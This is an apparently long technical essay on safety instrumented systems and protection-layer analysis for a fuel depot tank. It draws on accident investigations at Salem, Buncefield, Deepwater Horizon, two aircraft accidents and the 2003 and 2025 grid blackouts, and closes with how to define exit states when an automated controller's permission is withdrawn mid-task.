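Marszal's example is a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The protection system can shut off the fuel, but the operators must then purge and relight the furnace, which takes time and may spoil the product. Many companies therefore program the control system to turn the flame down first. This makes the plant safer, and the company may count it as a protection layer that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten.

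The control system may also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot. The 2016 edition allows the control system at most two roles in one accident sequence, and causing the upset counts as a role. If a pump fails for reasons unrelated to the controller, the company may count both the alarm and the automatic turndown. If a faulty control loop caused the low flow, the company may count only one of them. In practice that would have to be the alarm, because the turndown usually relies on the same flow sensor as the faulty loop.

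According to Marszal, detailed fault analysis supports the limit of two. Two functions that share only the central processor can together reach a risk reduction of 100, but the shared processor keeps any combination from reaching 1,000. A backup processor does not change this, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed. A main processor with an undetected fault stays in control. In a voted system, by contrast, every channel runs all the time and the logic compares their results.

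Under these rules, the calculation for the tank is flawed because the high alarm uses the ordinary level gauge. If the gauge sticks, the filling does not stop and the alarm does not sound. If half of the upsets are stuck gauges, the calculation cannot credit the alarm for that half, and the voted design allows 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ overfills a year, about four times the target. The depot needs an alarm with its own sensor, or a better trip.

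The same problem arises with people. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes the simplest approach as assuming that an operator whose mistake caused the upset will not respond correctly to the alarm either. A company can claim otherwise only with a detailed analysis of how the operator would discover the mistake and whether there would be time to correct it.

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel depots had submitted after the Buncefield fire. Many of the studies failed to show that the protection layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often appeared in more than one layer. Analysts usually gave the operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, copied from a table in the standard without evidence from the site. Several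 studies used lower failure probabilities for ordinary alarms and trips than the standard permits.

One company counted staff training as reducing the risk by a factor of five, and the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures as halving it. Removing both reductions would make the company's estimate ten times higher. Neither was appropriate in the view of Chambers and colleagues, who also found some of the company's other figures too cautious. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its result depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them.

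Eleven of the 15 depots relied on operators to respond to both of their high-level alarms, with no automatic trip. Most of the studies recommended a protection system built to the standard, typically one that closes the valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues thought this sensible given the problems they had found. The recommendation is more convincing than the calculations behind it, because an independent automatic trip would help under almost any plausible figures.

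### When the controller gets worse

Now suppose the depot gives the alarm its own sensor, so that the original calculation holds, and then installs a new controller that fills tanks faster but causes ten upsets a year instead of one every ten years. The arithmetic is the same whether the controller is a conventional program or one based on machine learning.

The operator responds correctly to nine of the ten, leaving one demand a year for the trip. The voted design now allows 0.00074 overfills a year, or about one every 1,300 years. This is 75 times the target, although the alarm and the trip work as well as before.

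To make up for this, the trip would need a PFD of 0.00001, at the strictest end of SIL 4. IEC 61511 requires companies to avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can, because they are very hard to achieve and maintain. Monthly proof tests would lower the PFD to about 0.00004, still four times the target. Weekly tests would meet the target according to the formula, but the formula ignores that each test gives a technician another chance to leave something switched off.

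One demand a year is also the upper limit of what IEC 61508 calls low-demand operation. Above that limit, a demand is increasingly likely to occur before a proof test reveals a hidden failure, so engineers use the hourly rate of dangerous failures instead of the PFD. Our single channel's rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

If demands were almost continuous, the tank would overflow about as often as the trip failed, provided someone repaired the trip after each failure. This limits the damage a bad controller can do, but the limit is too high to be much use. For the voted design, common-cause failures alone would allow nearly 0.0009 overfills a year, close to 90 times the target.

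The depot can also run the calculation backwards to find the highest rate of controller upsets that would still meet the target. With the target at 10⁻⁵, the alarm at 0.1 and the trip at 0.00074, the limit is about 0.13 upsets a year, or one every seven and a half years. That is about a third more upsets than the company assumed.

Even if a new controller caused no upsets, the depot would need about 22 years of operation on one tank to be 95 per cent confident that it stays below this limit. The depot can recognise a bad controller much sooner. IEC 61511 requires engineers to record the rate of demands they assumed when they specified the protection, so the depot can compare that figure with its alarm records. A controller that causes ten upsets a year will cause one about every five weeks. At the assumed rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more upsets in the first three months is about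 one in 3,000, so a second upset in that period would give the depot good reason to take the controller out of service.

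## Why do safeguards fail when they are needed?

The calculations for the petrol tank assume that technicians test the trip properly and leave it working. Official reports on three accidents describe how that assumption failed at sites with trained staff, written procedures and redundant equipment.

### Salem: breakers that stuck

Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers in series in the power supply that held its control rods out of the core. If either breaker opened, the rods would fall and stop the reaction. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment was fail-safe, because losing voltage released a latch that opened the breaker. The shunt trip needed current to open the breaker. An automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, but the operators' manual switch activated both devices.

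On 22 February 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 per cent power when it lost part of its electrical supply and the water level in the steam generators began to fall. The protection logic correctly signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level dropping and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, so nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed. They restarted the reactor, and on 25 February, at 12 per cent power, the breakers failed in the same way. This time the operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds. The next day, after questions from the regulator, the company re-examined a computer printout from the earlier shutdown and found the first failure.

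*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), a report to the regulator's commissioners, attributed both failures mainly to worn undervoltage attachments that lacked lubrication and proper maintenance. The company had done no preventive maintenance on these breakers since installing them. It had also had warnings from the neighbouring reactor, where a breaker failed a test in August 1982 and another failure followed during a real shutdown in January 1983. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Salem 1, but they did not follow the manufacturer's latest advice, and the work orders described the job as unrelated to safety, so it needed no quality review. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they first failed together.

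This is the clearest failure of execution in this history of accidents, at least on the day, because the sensors, the logic and the operators all responded correctly but a latch stuck. According to an analysis that Dircks cites, tripping the turbine within about 90 seconds would have kept the pressure within design limits even without a reactor trip. One operator, however, had doubted whether tripping the turbine was right.

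The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, puts the chance of core damage at about 0.2 per cent for each event. This may be too high, because the model made no allowance for the reactor's low power. Under the model's normal assumptions, one breaker fails in 0.15 per cent of demands, but once it has failed, a similar breaker has a 19 per cent chance of failing too. Both would therefore fail together about once in 3,500 demands, compared with about once in 440,000 if their failures were independent.

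In July 1983, the NRC told reactor owners to find the causes of every unplanned shutdown before restarting, and to test safety equipment after maintenance (*Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*). Plants with breakers like Salem's also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

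A federal rule that followed in 1984 requires reactors of Salem's general type to have separate equipment that trips the turbine and starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators if the normal shutdown system fails. The rule also requires some manufacturers' designs to have a second, different system for dropping the rods, but it did not require this of existing Westinghouse reactors such as Salem.

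While the regulator was still considering its response, W. Kerr asked at a meeting how an additional shutdown system fit a problem of poor maintenance and management, according to NRC minutes. The question is fair, because a company that neglects one system may also neglect a second. But a second system built with different equipment would not share the first one's latch, so the two are less likely to fail at the same time.

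### Buncefield: a padlock nobody understood

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at Buncefield from a pipeline that the depot's supervisors did not control. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising. The gauge's three alarms all used the same false reading. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 5.37. Shortly before the vapour exploded at 6.01, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The explosion injured more than 40 people.

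The independent high-level switch should have closed the valves. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group explains that the switch had a test lever with three positions. In normal use the lever was horizontal. Raising it imitated a full tank and set off the alarm. The lowered position was useful only when the same model of switch was installed to detect a low level. On Tank 912, lowering the lever disabled the switch.

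A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's lever horizontal. The manufacturer did not make this clear to the installers, who thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, a technician could leave the lever in the low position after a test, or the lever could drop there by itself. The switch would then no longer protect the tank, even though it had passed its test.

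The gauge's failure was no surprise either. It had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service, or about 50 times a year. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they did not always record the fault. The maintenance contractor visited repeatedly but never identified the cause. Even if only one in ten of those failures came at a bad moment during filling, the depot would have had five upsets a year, 50 times the rate in the tank calculation.

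One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Staff also kept an alarm clock in the control room to remind them when a tank was nearly full. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, calls the clock a cry for help from people who trusted neither the gauges nor the switches. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

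### Deepwater Horizon: two faults that may have cancelled out

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP was using at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, the crew misinterpreted a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. Oil and gas began to rise. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the sea floor, could still close the well, and at about 9.47 p.m. the crew managed to seal the space around the drill pipe. But gas above the seal had already reached the rig. The gas exploded two minutes later, killing 11 people.

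The last resort was the blind shear ram, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of metal scissors. It was meant to cut through the drill pipe and close the well completely. If the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed, an automatic system called the deadman would fire the ram. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could trigger it alone.

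Both pods had faults. The blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak to open the valve that drove the ram. In the yellow pod, the corresponding valve had two coils so that either could open it, but someone had wired one of them backwards. When both coils received current, they pulled against each other and the valve stayed shut.

Investigators also agree that the pipe was off-centre when the ram closed. The first forensic examination found that part of the pipe lay outside the blades and kept them from sealing the well, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP* reported in 2011. Investigators disagree mainly about when the ram closed.

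The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) concludes that the blowout preventer's blind shear ram probably closed on 20 April, just after the explosion. On this account, two coils in the yellow control pod were miswired to oppose each other, but a flat 9-volt battery left one without a command, so the other could open the valve that closed the ram. The pipe had already buckled because sealing the space around it left the pressure much higher inside than outside. The ram cut into the bent pipe without severing it, and reopened a well that the crew had just closed.

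In the same year, the federal court that decided the civil case found instead that neither pod worked on 20 April and that the ram first moved two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle cut a pin to trigger it. The court thought the pipe was more likely than not still centred on the first night, so a working deadman would have sealed the well. An expert for Transocean, which was responsible for maintaining the device, had testified that the ram fired on 20 April. He said the blue pod's battery had enough charge and the yellow pod's valve opened despite the reversed wiring. The court did not find these explanations credible.

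When investigators ran the deadman sequence on the yellow pod after the accident, the ram closed all three times, but only after a delay on the first. This fits the Chemical Safety Board's explanation, since it is what would happen if the small battery died during the first attempt. The explanation still depends on the battery having been too weak on the night of the accident, which nobody can now check. The Board does not rule out other explanations for the bent pipe.

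If the court is right, a fresh battery or a correctly wired coil would have prevented the oil spill. On the Board's account, neither would have made a difference, because the ram fired anyway and could not cut the off-centre pipe.

The ram had another weakness, which did not matter that night. For most of the drilling, the crew had used a thicker pipe that exceeded the manufacturer's rating for the ram. Their workaround was to cut the pipe with a stronger ram first and then seal the well. The deadman was not programmed to do this, so using the thicker pipe had put the automatic safeguard outside its limits while the manual one still worked.

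### Tests that pass

All three sites tested their safeguards, but the tests covered only part of what the safeguard had to do, and the fault was in another part. The Chemical Safety Board describes a similar case at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, where a process unit was overfilled, a high-level alarm did not sound, and an explosion followed.

| Site | What the test did | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
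| Salem | Opened the breakers every week with the shunt trip | A sticking undervoltage attachment, which technicians tested only every two months on each breaker |
| Buncefield | Raised the lever to imitate a full tank | A lever left in the wrong position afterwards |
| Deepwater Horizon | Closed the shear ram through its low-pressure valve | A fault in the high-pressure valve that the deadman used |
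| Texas City | Pushed the alarm's float up with a metal rod | A defect in the float that probably kept it from responding to liquid |

Partial tests cost more reliability than they seem to. Suppose the yearly test of the single-channel trip on our petrol tank finds nine out of ten hidden failures, and the rest persist until an overhaul every ten years. The probability of failure on demand, which was 0.0088 with perfect tests, is now

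0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 = 0.017

The failures that the test misses contribute more than those it finds, and the trip drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Testing every six months instead would only lower the figure to about 0.013, because the test would still miss the same failures.

Testing a safeguard can also cause it to fail. If one test in 100 leaves the trip disabled until the next test, this adds 0.01 to the probability of failure on demand, more than all the hidden equipment faults together. Testing more often doesn't reduce this risk, since each test is equally likely to leave the trip disabled. At Buncefield, the next test might not have revealed the problem, because raising the lever would set off the alarm whatever its position before the test. At Salem, frequent operation was a possible cause of the breakers' wear, and the regulator's staff objected when the company proposed to continue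 testing them weekly.

Redundancy also makes testing harder. The Deepwater Horizon's two pods contained four small computers, any of which was supposed to be able to complete the deadman sequence. If a crew cuts the power and hydraulic pressure and the ram closes, the crew knows only that at least one computer works, and the other three may have failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the industry standard published after the accident still allowed this kind of test. The manufacturer's factory procedure tested each computer separately, once by cutting the power first and once by cutting the hydraulic pressure first, and would have exposed the bad wiring in both pods.

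Given these failures, technicians should proof-test the whole path that a real demand would use, from sensor to valve, and test each redundant channel separately. To test a level switch, for example, they should raise the actual liquid level where that is safe. Some functions are hard to test fully. Cutting real drill pipe, for instance, can damage the shear ram. For such functions, the company has to rely on factory tests and inspections. Technicians should also record how the device behaves before they clean or adjust it. At Salem, someone lubricated a failed attachment before the manufacturer examined it, so the examination could not show how much friction there had been. After the test, a second person should confirm that everything is back in service, ideally by checking the device rather than the paperwork.

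Every real demand on a safeguard also tests the complete system, if somebody checks the result. Salem's owners could have learned of the fault from the shutdown of 22 February, three days before the breakers failed again.

### Bypasses left in place

A bypass deliberately disables a safeguard, usually so that technicians can test or repair it, or so that a plant can start up through conditions that would otherwise trip the plant. Bypasses are necessary, but the plant often keeps running normally without the safeguard, so a temporary bypass risks becoming permanent.

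Tanks at Buncefield operated for long periods without a working high-level switch. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank, and the replacement did not arrive until 1 July. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, had no switch for at least nine months. In the calculation for our tank, hidden failures leave a single-channel trip out of action for an average of 77 hours a year, so it would take 85 years to accumulate nine months of downtime.

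There are few reliable figures on how often industry bypasses its safeguards, partly because people who do it without permission rarely record it. A 2006 survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers estimated that workers permanently or temporarily defeated about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines. The estimate came from people who knew the workplaces, not from inspections. It is also a poor guide to process plants, because machine guards get in a worker's way far more often than an automatic trip on a tank does, but it is a reason not to assume that bypasses are rare.

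Companies manage bypasses by treating each one as a temporary change to the plant. Someone other than the person who wants the bypass approves it, for a stated reason and a limited time. The control room displays it continuously, and each shift tells the next about it. While the bypass is in place, the company either provides other protection, such as a person who watches the level and can stop the flow, or stops the operation. The safeguard's reliability calculation should include total hours in bypass as well as equipment failures, because leaving out those hours overstates how often the safeguard is available. Attackers can also disable safeguards on purpose, but none of the accidents described here involved an attack.

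### When the backup becomes the control

The eight supervisors at Buncefield filled tanks by waiting for the alarms, and each did it differently. Some fillings went past the high alarm, and a few also went past the high-high alarm when space was short. The written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable.

This was a reasonable adaptation to a difficult job. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, could see the full status of only one tank at a time and could not see the flow rate in two of their three pipelines. Using an alarm to end a filling is convenient when it sounds at the right level every time, though the guidance written after the fire forbids this practice. Each safeguard also became an excuse for the weakness of the other. The unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the independent switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which left the depot relying on the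 gauge.

The Macondo well had a similar problem. Company rules required two barriers against a blowout, and both companies counted the open blowout preventer as one, assuming that somebody or something would close it in time. BP then planned to remove much of the heavy drilling mud, which held back the oil and gas, before the crew placed another cement plug near the top. The cement at the bottom had failed, so removing the mud left the preventer as the only physical barrier.

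### Do more safeguards cause more accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Parts of these systems affect each other in ways nobody expects, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too fast for people to intervene. Adding a safeguard may make such a system less safe, because it is one more part that can interact with the others. It may also encourage managers to run the plant harder.

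One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its designers had added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as an extra precaution in case fuel melted. In 1966 a piece of this plating came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

One safeguard can defeat another even when no component is faulty. In the Chemical Safety Board's account of Macondo, the crew were right to close the seal around the pipe, and the seal worked, but the resulting pressure bent the pipe so that the shear ram could not cut it.

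The best-known reply to Perrow's theory comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, all of which seemed far safer than the theory would suggest. They found that people in these organisations watched one another's work, practised constantly, and passed decisions to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Staff could report their own mistakes without fear. In one often-told story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Airborne planes were sent to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and his superiors commended him the next day. At Buncefield, by contrast, a gauge stuck 14 times and the operations manager did not know how often it failed.

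These studies show that careful organisations can run complicated equipment well for long periods, but not that accidents are avoidable in general, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and few companies have a navy's money or time for training. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the optimists would expect, but Sagan found many more close calls than the good record suggested. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was there partly to check that the radar was still standing if communications failed. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have taken the loss of contact with both the bomber and the radar as a sign of a Soviet attack.

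Most of the failures at the three sites do not support Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. Lubricating a latch, locking a lever and replacing a battery are ordinary jobs, and people at each site had warnings or instructions that could have led them to do the work. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group says its report on Buncefield contains no new learning about preventing major accidents. Perrow's argument is more convincing as advice about design. Each additional safeguard brings hidden states that somebody has to know about and test, so adding safeguards will not make an organisation safer if it cannot maintain the ones it already has.

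Some improvements make a safeguard simpler. After the explosion, the manufacturer of the Buncefield switch added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below horizontal, the position that had disabled the switch. The pin worked even if nobody understood what the padlock was for.

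## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

The petrol tank is easy to safeguard because closing the inlet valve removes the danger, the tank can then stand for weeks without attention, and a needless closure causes little more than delay. "Block when in doubt" is a good rule for equipment like this, but it depends on the equipment having a safe state that it can reach from whatever state it is in.

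Some equipment doesn't meet these conditions. A draft of the definitions in IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), notes that equipment may have to pass through intermediate states before it reaches the final safe one. Sometimes a safe state exists only while the equipment is continuously controlled. The draft also explains that the concept of "fail safe" can be useful for fairly simple equipment whose failures engineers understand well, but the standard avoids the concept because it also covers much more complicated systems.

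| System | If everything stops | What it needs to stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| Metal press | A brake holds the ram still | Nothing more |
| Chemical reactor | The contents may keep reacting and heating up | Cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down |
| Aircraft in flight | It loses thrust and control | Controlled flight to a runway |
| Power grid | Whole regions lose electricity for hours | Supply that matches demand from second to second |

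The press is the textbook case of a machine that stopping makes safe, and the ILO Encyclopaedia gives cutting power to a machine's motor as an example of reaching a safe state. A chemical reactor, however, can keep heating up after its feed stops. Suppose a complete reaction would heat the uncooled contents by 200 degrees. If a tenth of the material is in the vessel but has not yet reacted, it can still add about 20 degrees. If half has built up unreacted because the vessel was too cold at the start, it can add about 100 degrees, which may be enough to burst the vessel. Closing the feed valve is right in both cases, but a trip that also cut power to the cooling pump and the stirrer could cause an accident. Nuclear fuel also keeps producing heat, about 6 per cent of its full output immediately after shutdown, and the core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down.

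### Two aircraft, two opposite errors

A thrust reverser redirects air from a jet engine to slow an aircraft after landing. It must stay closed in flight, and it must open promptly on a wet runway.

On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing away from Bangkok when its left thrust reverser opened. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. *Boeing 767-300ER*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes two valves that both had to act before the reverser could open. An isolation valve kept hydraulic pressure away from the reverser in flight, using switches that detected whether the aircraft was in the air or on the ground. A directional valve determined whether the pressure opened or closed the reverser, and a spring held this valve in the closing position.

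Boeing had also added a third safeguard, called auto-restow, because reversers on some earlier 747s had crept out of place in flight until the airstream pulled them open. If sensors on the 767 detected a slight movement, auto-restow briefly opened the isolation valve so that hydraulic pressure could push the reverser shut. This worked as long as the directional valve stayed in the closing position, but it removed one of the two locks in flight. The wires for both valves also ran through the same bundles. Investigators found that a short circuit during a restow could have moved the directional valve to the opening position, although they never identified the fault.

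The designers had reason to think an open reverser was survivable. More than 100 had opened in flight on earlier aircraft without causing control problems on large transports. Boeing had also tested the 767 with an open reverser, but at 220 knots with the engine idling. The Lauda engine was at climb power. Because the 767's engines sit almost directly in front of the wings, the reversed air disrupted the flow over the left wing, which lost about a quarter of its lift. The pilots would have needed to apply full corrective controls within four to six seconds. The FAA later required a third lock on the 767 and on other Boeing models that pilots could not be expected to control with a reverser open.

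The opposite error contributed to an accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), an interlock allowed the reversers to open only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, could come up under the same condition or when the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

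The pilot had banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the interlock blocked the spoilers and the reversers, and the crew could not override it. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots and a passenger.

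The interlock had worked as its designers specified, but the delay may well have decided the outcome. Recorded speeds show that the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.9 metres per second every second from when its left leg touched down until it left the runway. By a rough calculation, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end if it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown. That margin is thin, and standing water might have made the brakes less effective at the higher speed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had landed too fast and with more tailwind than the aircraft's limits allowed, when they could still have abandoned the landing. It also recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

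An override might have saved the aircraft at Warsaw, but it would also have created another way for a reverser to open in flight. Suppose an aircraft has two sensors, and each wrongly indicates "ground" on one flight in 1,000 and wrongly indicates "air" on one landing in 1,000. If the reverser needs both sensors to indicate "ground", and their errors are independent, it could open in the air on only one flight in a million, but it would stay locked on about two landings in 1,000. If either sensor is enough, the figures are reversed. Better evidence can reduce both errors. At Warsaw, the radio altimeter already read zero when the right leg touched down. But altimeters can also give false readings, so adding one reduces the trade-off without eliminating it.

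The right balance depends on the harm that each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, M the harm if the safeguard fails to stop the equipment, and F the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)F, which means when

*p* > F/(F + M)

For the press, the harm from a needless stop (F) is a few seconds of lost production and the harm from a missed danger (M) is an injured hand, so it should stop on the slightest suspicion. The threshold is 9 per cent if a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, and 50 per cent if the two are equally harmful, in which case doubt alone is no longer a reason to block.

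### The relays of August 2003

Disconnecting a generator or line in a power grid puts it in a safe state, but the grid as a whole has no such state because customers still need power and the remaining equipment has to supply it. A relay that correctly disconnects one line to protect it can therefore overload another.

This happened on 14 August 2003, after several high-voltage lines in Ohio had failed, some because of overgrown trees. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, explains the role of distance relays, which divide the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally indicates a fault. But if an overload raises the current by half and the voltage sags to 90 per cent of normal, the result also drops to 60 per cent of its usual value, even though the line has no fault.

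The relay setting most sensitive to such overloads is usually zone 3, which reaches well past the end of the protected line. It acts after a delay, as a backup in case another relay or breaker fails. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the heavily loaded Sammis–Star line in Ohio. There was no short circuit, and the relay operated as designed. The power moved to other lines, where more zone 3 relays tripped. For about three minutes the grid steadied after each loss. Then surges spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario too fast for any operator to intervene. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

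Many generators disconnected before they needed to. This undermined automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency falls so that the remaining generators can supply the rest. Some generators' relays tripped at 90 per cent of normal voltage or higher, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force saw no reason to set them above 80 per cent.

The relays also helped by separating the failing region from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed on, and by keeping generators in good condition for the restart. The grid lacked a smaller, earlier shutdown. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped might have prevented the blackout.

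### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 2025 developed in the opposite direction, through excessive voltage. The voltage in a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, which many generators absorb to keep the voltage down. If one of these generators disconnects because the voltage is too high, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises further for the others.

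ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
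| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

According to Enlit World, the Granada loss began when overvoltage protection tripped at a transformer that connected several renewable plants to the grid. The separation from France followed 24 seconds later. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. Spain and Portugal lost all power, and full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

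Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420. EPRI (2025) reports that wind and solar plants on the Spanish 400-kilovolt grid typically disconnected after about a second at 444 kilovolts, or 1.11 times the nominal voltage. Spain's highest permitted voltage was therefore only about 2 per cent below the level at which generators began to disconnect.

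The panel found no single root cause. Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations in the grid, but their measures reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. Spain had coils called shunt reactors that could absorb more, but operators switched them by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid.

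Load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and here high voltage had caused the shortage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding might have saved the Ohio grid in 2003 but did not help in Spain, so no single emergency response is right for every grid failure.

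### Staying on, slowing down and stopping in stages

Grid engineers use ride-through requirements to keep protective disconnections from spreading a failure. These rules require a generator to stay connected through a disturbance of a given size for a given time. The trip setting must allow at least that long but still disconnect the generator before the disturbance exceeds what the equipment can tolerate. Larger deviations damage equipment faster, so they allow less time. In EPRI's figures for Spain, plants typically tripped after about one second at 1.11 times nominal voltage and after 0.2 seconds at 1.2 times.

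Ride-through allows time to correct a disturbance, but something else has to correct it. Higher trip settings in Spain would have kept more generators absorbing reactive power, but they would not have connected the idle shunt reactors. The panel therefore recommends improving both voltage control and protection settings.

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which suits a press with a spring-loaded brake. A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake the machine and then cuts the power, which suits a heavy steel roll that might otherwise coast for minutes. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on, so a robot can keep holding up a heavy part.

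The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power may move again. But category 1 relies on the motor and drive to slow the machine, and they may be the source of the trouble. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds whether or not the machine has slowed down.

Another option is to continue at a reduced level. In the process industries, for example, a furnace control can turn down the flame before the protection system shuts off the fuel. A twin-engine aircraft can fly to an airport on one engine. In 2003, most of New England separated from the failing grid and kept its power because it had enough generation and load shedding to balance supply with demand.

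Engineers can also limit how often a safeguard stops the plant needlessly. IEC 61511 requires them to specify a maximum rate of these spurious trips for each protection function. The limit matters for safety because startup and shutdown are among the most dangerous times in a plant's operation, though companies often think of it as a limit on lost production.

Suppose a chemical plant would have an explosion once in 100 years without a trip, and the trip fails on one demand in 100. That leaves 0.0001 explosions a year. If the trip also shuts the plant down needlessly once a year, and one restart in 1,000 ends in an explosion, the restarts add 0.001 a year. The trip is still well worth having, since it cuts the total risk by a factor of nine. But ten-elevenths of the remaining risk comes from needless trips, so a sensor that halved them would reduce the risk five times as much as one that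 never missed a real demand.

### Withdrawing permission in mid-task

The same difficulty arises when a company revokes an automated system's permission to act while a job is under way. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions are not atomic: they can stop halfway and leave the equipment in a condition nobody planned for. Engineers therefore have to define an exit state, the condition in which the system should leave the equipment, and get it approved in advance.

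A robot may lose permission to move even when it has no fault and its next movement poses no hazard. An emergency stop is often the wrong response in this case, because an abrupt halt carries its own risks and there is no danger to justify them.

Suppose an automated controller at the fuel depot is switching a pipeline delivery from tank 1, which is nearly full, to tank 2. It opens the valve on tank 2 before closing the one on tank 1, so that the moving fuel always has somewhere to go. The right way to stop depends on how much of the switch the controller has completed.

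| Phase | If the controller simply freezes | A suitable exit state |
|---|---|---|
| Only tank 1 is open | Tank 1 keeps filling | An operator takes over, with time to switch tanks or stop the pipeline |
| Both tanks are open | Both keep filling, and fuel may run from one into the other | Tank 1 closed and tank 2 filling under an operator's control |
| Only tank 2 is open | Tank 2 keeps filling | Filling continues until an operator takes over, or the pipeline slows and the valve closes |

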